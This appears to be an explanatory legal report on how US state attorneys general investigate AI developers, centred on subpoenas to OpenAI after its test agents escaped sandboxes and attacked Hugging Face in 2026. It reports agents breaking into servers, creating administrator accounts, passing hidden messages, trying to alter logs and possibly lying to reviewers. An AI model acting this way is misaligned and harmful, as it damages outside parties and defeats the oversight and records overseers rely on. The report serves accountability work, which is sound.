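The state's lawyers normally take sworn testimony last, when they have read enough to ask good questions. With AI records, there is a case for first taking testimony from an engineer who maintains the logging systems. The engineer can explain what the company records, where it keeps the files, who can erase them and when they expire. The lawyers can then base their main demand on the company's actual systems instead of guessing at their names.

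### What confidentiality costs

Most states balance these powers by restricting what officials can reveal. In California, an official who discloses a company's confidential business information from an investigation commits a misdemeanor and can no longer serve in the department. Texas bars the attorney general's office from showing documents to outsiders unless the company consents or a court orders it. Colorado instead lets the attorney general decide whether to open an investigation's records to the public.

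Secrecy is somewhat useful to the state, since a company is more likely to hand over a candid post-mortem if competitors won't see it. It also protects companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. But the public loses a lot. When an attorney general investigates and then drops the matter, outsiders normally won't see the company's answers and may never learn that the state asked for them. If those answers describe a flaw in common testing software, other developers won't learn of it from the state either.

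The restrictions ease when a state sues, because California and Texas both let their attorneys general use the evidence in court. California's complaint, for example, made public OpenAI's admission about losing control of its agents.

Confidentiality rules also affect how states work together. California's law lets the attorney general share evidence with prosecutors in other states if they agree to keep it confidential as far as their own law permits. Texas's rule is stricter, so a coalition that includes Texas would need the company's consent. Companies often consent because they can then sign one confidentiality agreement with the whole coalition, answer one set of requests, and avoid forty separate disputes. The states share the work of reading the documents, but they all depend on the office that drafted the demand.

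### Three demands to OpenAI

Colorado and New York are among the states leading the investigation behind the June 12 subpoena, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which cites the *New York Times*. Neither state had announced the investigation. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) relied on one unnamed person for the subpoena's contents. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details the next day, but none had replied by the time Condon's article was published.

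*OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters saw the subpoena, and their newspaper gives the best account of its contents. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the newspaper's list of subjects, which includes advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, company policies, and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them.

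Alabama published its full subpoena, which is dated August 20 and gave OpenAI until September 14 to answer. By The Next Web's count, six of its requests follow the fifteen-state letter almost word for word, so if OpenAI deleted material covered by those requests after August 3, it had already received a written description of that material.

The table compares the reach of the three demands. The entries for New York are guesses from the published list of subjects.

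| Record | Fifteen-state letter | Alabama's subpoena | New York-led subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI must do | Keep it | Hand it over | Hand it over |
| Transcripts of the July tests | Covered | Covered | Doubtful, since the subpoena came a month earlier |
| Earlier escapes by agents | Covered | Covered, with no start date | Perhaps, under "deep learning models" |
| Names of staff who raised concerns | Only records about people who knew of the listed topics | Covered, for any model test | Not listed |
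| Tests of ChatGPT for sycophancy | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Research on keeping users engaged | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Records about teenage users | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Reports that outside investigators gave OpenAI | Covered, if about the break-in | Covered | Doubtful |
| Files that only outside investigators hold | Not covered | Covered only if OpenAI has a right to them | Doubtful |

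METR's reviewers gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish only thirty. Alabama's subpoena covers the private report, but getting the reviewers' working papers, which include well over a thousand pages of analysis, may require a separate subpoena to METR.

Alabama's subpoena has no request specifically about what OpenAI told the public, which is odd in an investigation of deceptive practices. The state may still get some of this material, because one request covers all materials relating to any policy or practice for keeping evaluations safe. The subpoena defines "relating to" very broadly, so a draft safety report saying that tests run in isolated environments probably counts. A state that wants such drafts would do better to request them explicitly.

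### Why AI records are hard to keep and to read

The first difficulty is the volume of records. METR's reviewers worked with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 on computing to have AI agents read for them. They found the agents unreliable and couldn't rule out that the agents had lied, because the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. A state that used AI agents this way would have to defend the method in court.

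Alabama's format instructions look like boilerplate from an earlier kind of case. The affidavit form still has 2025 printed on its date line. OpenAI must deliver ordinary documents as page images, no more than 1,000 to a folder, on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive. At 500 words a page, the 1,300 transcripts would make nearly four million images in about 3,900 folders. The subpoena exempts databases, and the two sides can agree on another format, so OpenAI may not have to deliver the transcripts this way. But an attorney general who demands transcripts ought to request searchable text from the start, with the time of every action. The transcripts that METR's reviewers received had only approximate start and end times. OpenAI retrieved exact times for twenty actions but told the reviewers it couldn't reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available.

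Some records also expire quickly. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 the judge handling discovery in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have erased, and OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy. The order ended that autumn. Anyone investigating what ChatGPT said to teenagers also risks losing evidence to deletion. A letter from an attorney general may trigger the duty to preserve records, but a court order, unlike a letter, settles whether that duty overrides a user's request to delete a conversation.

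Repairs can unintentionally destroy evidence. After agents took over a server that supplied test machines with software, OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and, according to its technical report on the incident, preserved the server's storage. On July 20 responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding databases and storage. This was sensible security work, but it took place two weeks before the letter from the fifteen attorneys general arrived. Any log stored only on a wiped machine would be lost unless someone had copied it first, so a state should ask which machines OpenAI copied.

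The tests also lose data. An agent's temporary workspace sometimes resets mid-task, which wipes its recent history. METR's reviewers estimate that their transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had also tried to edit or delete the messages. The reviewers saw no attempt succeed, but by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator rights on the machines that hosted it.

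Finally, a company may describe an incident in different words than the state does. California calls what happened a "loss of control", Alabama refers to "unauthorized intrusion", and SB 53 has its own definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behavior does not always fit its traditional categories of safety or security incident. According to its chronology, staff noticed the agents' message board in May and responders looked into suspicious activity in June, but the company did not open a security incident until July 5. If a state had asked for "all incident reports", OpenAI could perhaps have answered truthfully with a file that began on July 5.

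Counts have the same problem. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that California counted "over 80" losses of control in its complaint and "at least 80" in its press release. The more serious uncertainty is what counts as a single loss of control. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could be counted as one loss of control or as 700.

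### Redrafting a vague request

Suppose that a state is investigating the developer from the previous section, whose safety report said that "tests run in isolated, monitored environments". A junior lawyer drafts this request:

> Produce all safety documents.

A judge might well find it too indefinite under *Morton Salt*. If the company doesn't object, the result could be worse, because it can choose its own meaning of "safety" and send brochures, published reports and the fire-drill schedule. A better version would read:

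> "Test" means any training or evaluation run in which a model could run commands or use tools. "Boundary Event" means any occasion during a Test when a model reached, or tried to reach, a computer, network, account or file that the staff running the Test did not mean it to reach, whatever the company calls it and whether or not anyone opened a ticket. "Record Systems" means the transcript store; the network logs of the Test machines and of the server that supplies their software; the security-alert system; the incident tracker; the chat channels of the evaluation and incident-response teams; and the safety committee's minutes. (1) For each month from January 1, 2026 to the date of this demand, state under oath how many Boundary Events the company knows of, counting successes and failed attempts separately, and explain how the company searched for them and what it counted as one. (2) For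 each successful Boundary Event, give its date, the date any employee first learned of it, the outside systems the model reached, and the company's name for the event. (3) Produce from the Record Systems every alert, ticket, message and minute about each successful Boundary Event, and the transcripts of the models involved, as searchable text with the time of each action. (4) Produce every draft and final version, with comments, of any public statement since January 1, 2025 that the company isolates or monitors its Tests. (5) For each Record System, state how long the company keeps its contents, and list every deletion, reset or rebuild since January 1, 2026 that may have removed records of a Boundary Event.

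"Boundary Event" is a deliberately invented term. It describes what happened on the machine, so the company cannot argue that the event was really a bug, a near miss or an unremarkable alert. In OpenAI's chronology, it would cover the events of May and June as well as those of July.

Naming the record systems in the demand limits where the company must search, which answers the complaint that the demand is too burdensome. It also keeps the company from searching only the legal department's files. The drafter needs to know what these systems are, which is the reason to take an engineer's testimony early. The list should describe each system by what it does, since product names change.

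A start date of January 1, 2026 is early enough to include the months before anyone noticed a problem. According to OpenAI, its agents wrote their first known file to the software server on April 20, more than two months before the period OpenAI chose for METR's reviewers to examine. The demand for drafts goes back a year further because a company may have written a sentence long before a test proved it false.

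The sworn count is valuable because a company can't easily hide it, the way it can hide its worst document among four million pages. But the oath covers only what the company knows, so a company that has barely looked can truthfully swear to a low figure. The first request therefore covers how the company searched, since the method can change the count. METR's reviewers started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A plain search for messages on the agents' main board later turned up 1,196.

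The request for retention periods and deletions lets the state investigate missing records. If the company wiped a machine, the state can compare the date of the wipe with the date of the preservation demand. The company also has to disclose gaps that the state's lawyers might otherwise have missed.

The developer's lawyers would have one good objection, that "tried to reach" covers too much. A model that can't install a piece of software may try dozens of blocked addresses, and nobody at the company would regard that as an escape. If the state dropped failed attempts, though, it would miss the best evidence of warning signs. A random sample is a reasonable compromise. If the company has 40,000 transcripts, the state can pick 500 at random and have people read the relevant parts. If 10 contain a serious attempt, the estimated rate is 2%, which is about 800 transcripts, and the true number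 is probably between 400 and 1,500. The state can then demand the full transcripts for the months where the sample found the most such attempts.

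## Enforcing the demand when the company objects

Even a well-drafted demand may produce very little. In most states, an attorney general must ask a judge to order compliance before punishing a company for ignoring a demand, so a company that thinks the demand is unlawful, or just doesn't want to comply, can make the state wait. California waited less than seven weeks before it sued OpenAI.

### California and OpenAI

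The case grew out of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, and its agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be after the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. On August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised part of its own research systems.

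Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI gave it little beyond public material, a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders and an admission of more than 80 losses of control. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that outside researchers have also found fewer than OpenAI admitted. Some of the gap may come from what each count includes, but the public probably hasn't heard of dozens of these incidents.

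The state makes its other claims on information and belief. It alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them, broke its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. No court has ruled on any of this.

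OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. The statements that Boone and NPR quote do not dispute the figure of 80.

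Seven weeks is a short time for a large company to answer a broad subpoena, and companies often hand over records in batches with the sensitive ones last, so the small number of messages doesn't prove that OpenAI was stalling. The alleged refusal to describe every incident is harder to excuse, because a company that can count more than 80 incidents presumably has a list of them and could have sent it quickly.

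California is suing under its unfair competition law and its nuisance statute. It is seeking penalties, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, and a court order changing how the company works. The penalties could be small. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The state would need to count each misleading statement, or each customer who saw one, to reach a sum large enough to matter to OpenAI. The court order and the records that the state can now seek through discovery matter more than the penalties.

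Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Press coverage through early December mentions no court response from OpenAI. That isn't surprising, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, and judges and opposing lawyers often allow more time.

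### What a company can do

Most companies start by negotiating. Their lawyers ask for more time, offer the easy records first, and try to get the state to drop some requests. The state often agrees because it gets some records sooner than it would through a court. In return, it can ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the state's deadline to sue. OpenAI has a further reason to avoid an open fight with the 42-state coalition, because investors would pay attention to any court filing about its safety tests. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing about a week before the coalition's subpoena arrived, and Harvey reports that the listing could value it at nearly $1 trillion.

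A company can also hand over records with parts blacked out. The Alabama Attorney General's Office tried to limit this in its subpoena to OpenAI. The subpoena allows redactions only for privilege and requires a searchable log of the author, recipients, date and subject of every document that OpenAI withholds or redacts. Redacting a passage because it was commercially sensitive would break these instructions, though a judge might allow it. The redactions that California complains about are odd because OpenAI had already sent the messages to outsiders, and privilege rarely covers such messages. OpenAI may have been hiding the names of organizations its agents had attacked, or details that would help other attackers.

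A company that thinks the demand is invalid can ask a state court to cancel or narrow it by filing a motion to quash. Massachusetts allows 21 days to file and Texas 20, or less if the records are due sooner. Filing usually makes the investigation public, which is one reason companies with a decent objection sometimes don't raise it.

The company can also refuse and wait for the state to go to court. In New York, a company that ignores an attorney general's subpoena generally risks only a $50 penalty, plus any damages, until a judge orders it to comply. The greater harm is to its reputation and its standing with the judge who eventually hears the dispute.

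Finally, the company can sue the attorney general in federal court, usually by arguing that the demand violates the First Amendment or that federal law overrides state law.

### What a state can do

The state usually responds by asking a judge to enforce the demand. In California, the attorney general files a petition, and the judge orders the company to appear and explain why it hasn't complied. If the subpoena is valid, the judge orders the company to obey it. Refusal can count as contempt of court only after that second order.

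California sent Facebook its first subpoena in June 2018, while investigating the leak of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In November 2019, after what it described as slow and incomplete answers, it petitioned a court to enforce its demands. California sued OpenAI within 47 days, without filing such a petition first.

Contempt can work quickly once a judge has ruled. In the New York attorney general's investigation of Donald Trump's business, a judge ordered Trump in February 2022 to produce documents, held him in contempt in April and fined him $10,000 a day. Trump paid $110,000 and the judge lifted the contempt order that summer. At the same rate, an AI developer would owe $3.65 million a year, which it might be willing to pay to withhold an embarrassing file. A judge can set a much higher fine, but would probably start low and raise it.

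Suing gets the state more than a petition would. A plaintiff in California can normally request documents ten days after delivering the complaint, and the defendant has 30 days to respond. In many civil suits, a defendant can freeze discovery by filing a motion arguing that the suit attacks its free speech, but California doesn't allow that motion against enforcement suits that its attorney general brings in the people's name. The state could therefore have its first answers about six weeks after delivering its complaint, though there are usually delays. Large cases in San Francisco often go to a judge who puts discovery on hold until the first conference, and OpenAI could try to move the case to federal court, a tactic that delayed Florida's suit for most of the summer.

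A state that sues early also has to commit to its claims before seeing the files, and it opens itself to discovery. OpenAI can ask, for example, what California's officials knew about AI testing and when. California was under little deadline pressure, since its unfair competition law allows four years to sue. It more likely sued early because of the refusal it describes and the risk of another attack.

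### Objecting that a demand is too broad or comes from the wrong state

*Exxon Mobil v. Attorney General* (2018) is the closest precedent for a demand about what a company's researchers knew. In April 2016, Massachusetts Attorney General Maura Healey ordered Exxon to produce records on climate change, some dating back to 1976. Journalists had reported that Exxon's scientists had understood for decades the risks of burning fossil fuels. Healey wanted to know whether the company had deceived consumers and investors in the state.

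Exxon argued that Massachusetts had no power over it because it is based in Texas and no longer owned gas stations in Massachusetts. The state's highest court disagreed, pointing to more than 300 stations there that sold gasoline under Exxon's brands and to Exxon's right to control their advertising. Since Healey was investigating whether Exxon had misled consumers about the product, the company's internal research was relevant wherever it had been done.

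An AI developer would have a harder time with this argument. OpenAI has no franchisees; it sells subscriptions directly to people in every state and writes its own advertising. Its best argument would be that the Hugging Face attack started in a laboratory and had nothing to do with selling ChatGPT in Alabama. The facts do differ somewhat, because Exxon's research concerned the gasoline that Massachusetts drivers were buying, while the July tests involved unreleased models. California doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

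Exxon also argued that the demand was too broad. The Massachusetts court said that a demand is too burdensome if it seriously interferes with a company's functioning, for example by taking up too many of its staff or removing records it needs. Exxon's argument was weaker because it had already been collecting similar records for New York's attorney general. OpenAI would have similar trouble arguing that copying the roughly 1,300 transcripts it has already gathered for METR's reviewers would disrupt its business. It could still object to requests that would require searching years of chat messages, and a judge would probably narrow those.

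The courts upheld the demand, but slowly. A trial judge ordered Exxon to comply in January 2017, nine months after Healey's demand. The state's highest court agreed in April 2018, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2019. Healey sued Exxon that October, three and a half years after asking for the records.

### Objecting that the demand punishes speech

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for what they say, and an investigation can count as punishment. To win on this ground, the target has to show that its speech was protected, that the official's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was the reason for the action.

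Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, has shown that the target of a state attorney general's demand can block it in federal court. In November 2023 it reported that the social network X was placing companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Within days the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of the group, calling it "radical" and "anti-free speech", and demanded records of its internal operations and funding. Media Matters sued and presented evidence that its staff had held back stories for fear of legal trouble. A judge blocked the demand in April 2024, in large part because of Paxton's own statements, and a federal appeals court upheld that ruling in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025).

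OpenAI could not easily make the same argument. California, Alabama and the other states began asking about its tests after its agents had broken into another company's computers, and they would have had reason to ask even if OpenAI had never said anything. The states do quote the company's own reports, but using them as evidence is different from punishing the company for speaking. An attorney general could still give a developer the beginnings of a retaliation claim by announcing an investigation a week after its chief executive criticized a state bill, and mentioning the criticism.

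Some developers might object instead that a state is forcing them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to publish reports on how they handle hate speech, extremism and similar content. A subpoena doesn't usually raise this issue, because it requires a company to hand over existing documents, not to publish anything. Written questions are more likely to raise it, especially if they require a company to label its own conduct. For example, "How many times did your models reach an outside network?" is safer than "How many times did you endanger the public?"

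### Going to federal court too early

For years, federal judges usually refused to hear a company's challenge to a state subpoena until a state court had ordered the company to comply. In October 2014 Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, sent Google a 79-page subpoena about illegal drugs, pirated films and other unlawful material available through its services. Google persuaded a federal judge to block it. In *Google v. Hood* (2016), the appeals court lifted the block because Hood couldn't enforce the subpoena without going to state court, where Google could raise the same objections. The appeals court didn't decide whether Hood had the right to the records.

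Twitter lost for a similar reason. After it banned Trump in January 2021, Paxton demanded its records on how it moderates posts. Twitter called this retaliation and sued in California. In *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the suit was too early because Twitter could ignore the demand without penalty and hadn't shown that its moderation had changed. The court also accepted that Texas could investigate whether Twitter's statements about its moderation were misleading.

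In 2026 the Supreme Court allowed some of these suits in federal court. First Choice Women's Resource Centers runs pregnancy centers in New Jersey that discourage abortion. In November 2023 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed its records, including information identifying donors, to find out whether it had misled donors and clients. First Choice sued, but lower federal courts ruled that it had done so too early. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the demand for donors' names was an injury because it discouraged people from supporting the group. First Choice could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state judge to order it to comply. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

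The ruling matters less for an AI developer than for an advocacy group. Donors may stop giving if they fear exposure, but a transcript of an agent attacking a server doesn't identify anyone's political beliefs. *Google v. Hood* is probably still a good guide to what happens if a developer objects only that a demand is broad or expensive.

*First Choice* gives OpenAI a second objection, besides breadth, to Alabama's request for the names of staff who raised safety concerns. It builds on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped the state from forcing the civil rights organization to reveal its members. OpenAI could argue that its engineers will stop raising concerns if their names go to a state investigator. The comparison is imperfect, because employees who complain to their boss aren't an association of political activists, and a state that wants to protect whistleblowers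 needs to know who they are. Alabama could avoid this dispute by asking for the complaints with a code in place of each name, then asking for particular names when it has a reason.

Suing in state court also helps a state because, under a doctrine from *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal judges generally refuse to interfere with a state's enforcement case once it is under way. In *Google v. Hood*, the appeals court found that the doctrine didn't apply because Hood had only sent a subpoena. California has filed a suit, so OpenAI would now have trouble getting a federal judge to block the state's subpoena in a separate case.

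The table shows how long these disputes took.

| Demand | What the recipient did | Result | Time since the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi to Google, October 2014 | Sued in federal court | Appeals court held the suit was too early | 18 months |
| Massachusetts to Exxon, April 2016 | Asked a state court to cancel it | State's highest court ordered Exxon to comply | 24 months |
| Texas to Twitter, January 2021 | Sued in federal court | Appeals court held the suit was too early | 14 months |
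| Texas to Media Matters, November 2023 | Sued in federal court | Appeals court kept the demand blocked | 18 months |
| New Jersey to First Choice, November 2023 | Sued in federal court | Supreme Court let the suit proceed | More than two years |
| California to OpenAI, September 2026 | Sent a small part of what the state wanted | State sued | 47 days |

Most demands end in a negotiated handover within months. Google and Twitter fought unusually hard, and although both lost on appeal, they withheld their records for more than a year. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. By the time a state reads the test records of a dangerous model, the company may have retired it, and the records will be useful mainly for penalties and for judging the company's honesty. The company must still preserve evidence during the dispute.

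### Objecting that federal law overrides the state's

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) says the order told the US attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, for example because they regulate interstate commerce or are preempted (overridden) by a conflicting federal law. The task force started work in January. An internal Justice Department memo said the aim was to let AI companies innovate "without cumbersome regulation", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The memo tells the task force to consult White House advisers about which state laws to challenge.

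The order doesn't cancel any state law. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue, but only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can preempt a state law. The law firm Baker Botts likewise concludes in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* that creating the task force is not enough to displace state law.

The task force can still cause delay. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenging Colorado's AI law. Trump's order had named no other state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes.

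xAI did worse in Minnesota, which bans AI tools that produce realistic nude images of people. The company sued the state's attorney general on July 27, days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department backed it, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records.

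Both suits attack statutes written for AI. A demand for records under an ordinary consumer-protection law is much harder to challenge, since the same law applies to businesses like car dealers and gyms. OpenAI would also have trouble arguing preemption this early. A state can get a subpoena enforced without proving its case, so a company that argues preemption at that stage has to show that federal law rules out the whole investigation. Google made this argument in the Hood case, citing a federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, and the appeals court found it too soon to decide.

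Congress could change this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) notes that in mid-November a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, was still before Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will then control both houses. The leading AI companies have also signed a White House agreement on developing AI responsibly, but NPR reports that it is nonbinding, so it can't preempt state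 laws.

If a federal law overrode state AI laws but spared state laws that apply to every business, claims under SB 53 would be at risk, but claims that a company deceived its customers would probably survive. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public is ordinary consumer protection. Its request that a judge change how OpenAI tests models also rests on old statutes, but it looks more like regulating AI, and OpenAI would certainly argue that it is. Florida's request to halt the development of new models would be at even greater risk. If a judge struck out those requests, the states would have a weaker argument for getting records about current tests, but they could still ask for records that show whether past statements were true.

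### Objecting that the state is playing politics

OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out has some basis. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but California's complaint names only OpenAI and its nonprofit parent. Most attorneys general are elected, so they also benefit from suing famous defendants.

Being singled out is rarely a legal defense. A company has to show that the state treated it differently from similar companies and did so for an improper reason, such as its political views. An agency that can't pursue everyone may start with the worst case it knows of. Critics accused Massachusetts Attorney General Maura Healey of joining a political campaign against Exxon, and Exxon asked the court to disqualify her over remarks she had made at a press conference with other attorneys general. The court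 refused because an attorney general may tell the public about an investigation.

Attorneys general face few other checks when they choose a target. Florida's consumer-protection law requires a decision that a suit serves the public interest before it is filed, but leaves that decision to the attorney general who wants to sue. In the complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General states that the suit serves the public interest.

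Attorneys general from both parties have taken action against OpenAI, which makes a partisan motive less likely, although officials of both parties can be tempted to target the same unpopular company. The Republican attorneys general of Florida and Alabama acted while a Republican president was trying to restrain state regulation of AI. According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office, Steve Marshall said when announcing the state's subpoena that states have to protect their consumers while leaving room for innovation. Boone counts at least eight states that had sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users before California did.

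Only the developers have the facts needed to judge whether OpenAI deserved to be first. Because a state demanded an answer, the public knows that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If Anthropic and Meta have never had to give a comparable number under a subpoena, nobody outside those companies can say whether OpenAI's record is worse than theirs or just better known. California said in September that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with its laws (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It could answer OpenAI's complaint by asking every large developer the same question, with the same definition of a loss of control.

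## Winning the internal files in court: the Minnesota tobacco case

California waited 47 days for OpenAI's records before suing. Minnesota sued the cigarette companies in August 1994 and spent almost four years getting their records. By the time the case settled in May 1998, the companies had handed over about 35 million pages, and anyone can now search most of those pages online.

### What was already public

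From the 1950s to the early 1990s, cigarette companies never paid a smoker any damages. At first they argued that nobody had proved smoking causes cancer. After the government required warning labels, they argued that everybody knew the risks and smokers had chosen to take them. They also drained their opponents' funds. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds explained that the company had won by making the other side spend all of its money.

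Some of the tobacco industry's internal files came out in the 1980s, when lawyers for the New Jersey smoker Rose Cipollone obtained thousands of pages, including a 1972 memo about the industry's strategy of creating doubt. In a companion case, a federal judge found enough evidence of fraud to open some documents the companies claimed were privileged. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 1992 on procedural grounds. It also removed the judge from the case because of his remarks, including one that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The smokers' law firm asked to withdraw the next year, after ten years of litigation.

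The biggest leak came in 1994, when Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of the tobacco company's files. In a 1963 memo, its general counsel wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Other documents showed lawyers steering scientific research. An anonymous sender passed a set of the files to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and the university's library put it online in 1995.

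Many observers therefore thought there was little left to find, and the companies offered Minnesota only what they had already produced in other cases. The state refused the offer. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages in all its earlier litigation and eventually gave Minnesota more than four million. Philip Morris had produced about 140,000 and gave Minnesota more than six million.

### The claim and the lawyers

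Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies together. They sought $1.77 billion for the cost of treating smoking-related illness, plus punitive damages, according to the Minnesota Daily. Suing for their own costs let them avoid the defense that had beaten individual smokers, which was that the smokers had chosen to smoke. The state also relied on consumer-protection statutes, which did not require it to prove that any particular smoker had believed a particular advertisement.

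Humphrey hired a Minneapolis firm, Robins, Kaplan, Miller & Ciresi, which worked for a share of whatever the state recovered. This mattered because the companies usually tried to bankrupt the other side. Three of the firm's lawyers, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), later wrote the fullest account of the case, *Decades of Deceit*. They wrote as advocates, but Chief Judge Toussaint's (2000) appeals court opinion in *State Ex Rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc* supports their account of how the documents came out.

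### The companies' own indexes

The tobacco companies' lawyers first objected that they did not know what Minnesota meant by "smoking and health", "addictive" or "document destruction policies". An AI developer might object in a similar way to a request for "all safety documents".

Minnesota's most useful early demand was for the companies' indexes of their documents. After the Cipollone case, the industry's lawyers had built databases of every document about smoking and health, and R.J. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its share. With these indexes, the state could see which documents existed and request them by number, and the companies could no longer hide important documents among irrelevant ones.

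The companies replied that the indexes were protected because their lawyers had prepared them for litigation. The trial judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ordered the companies to hand over each document's number, date, author, recipients, title and type, but let them black out anything that revealed a lawyer's opinion of it. The companies argued that the choice of documents itself revealed their lawyers' strategy. Fitzpatrick answered that it revealed nothing because the indexes had millions of entries.

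The law also required Minnesota to show that it couldn't get the same information another way without undue hardship. Fitzpatrick calculated that five lawyers reading a page a minute, twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected. The companies appealed all the way to the US Supreme Court and lost. The dispute took sixteen months and eight court orders, and the state received the indexes in June 1996.

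### Hidden files and sanctions

Philip Morris had moved some of its most sensitive research to an affiliate's laboratory in Cologne, Germany, and argued that it did not have to produce the affiliate's documents. Minnesota found a handwritten note in the files of the company's former research director, Thomas Osdene, that began "Ship all documents to Cologne". Osdene invoked his right not to incriminate himself when asked about the note under oath. In March 1997 Judge Fitzpatrick ordered Philip Morris to search its affiliates' files and called its failure to do so an "egregious attempt to hide information".

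American Tobacco, which Brown & Williamson had absorbed, disobeyed Fitzpatrick's May 1997 order to produce research documents and answer questions about them. The company challenged his authority, lost its appeals, and sent evasive answers less than ten hours before a hearing on sanctions. He fined it $100,000 and stripped the privilege from 1,114 documents. At the end of the trial he told jurors they could assume that the missing research would have hurt the company.

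The fine was tiny for a cigarette maker, but losing privilege over the documents was a much heavier penalty because the company could not pay to undo it.

### Opening the privileged documents

The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents, totaling over a million pages, as privileged. Many of them were about science. R.J. Reynolds withheld more than 2,500 research reports by Frank Colby, one of its scientists, arguing that he was a consultant to its legal department. Colby testified that his analysis of smoking and health was mostly "channeled through the lawyers".

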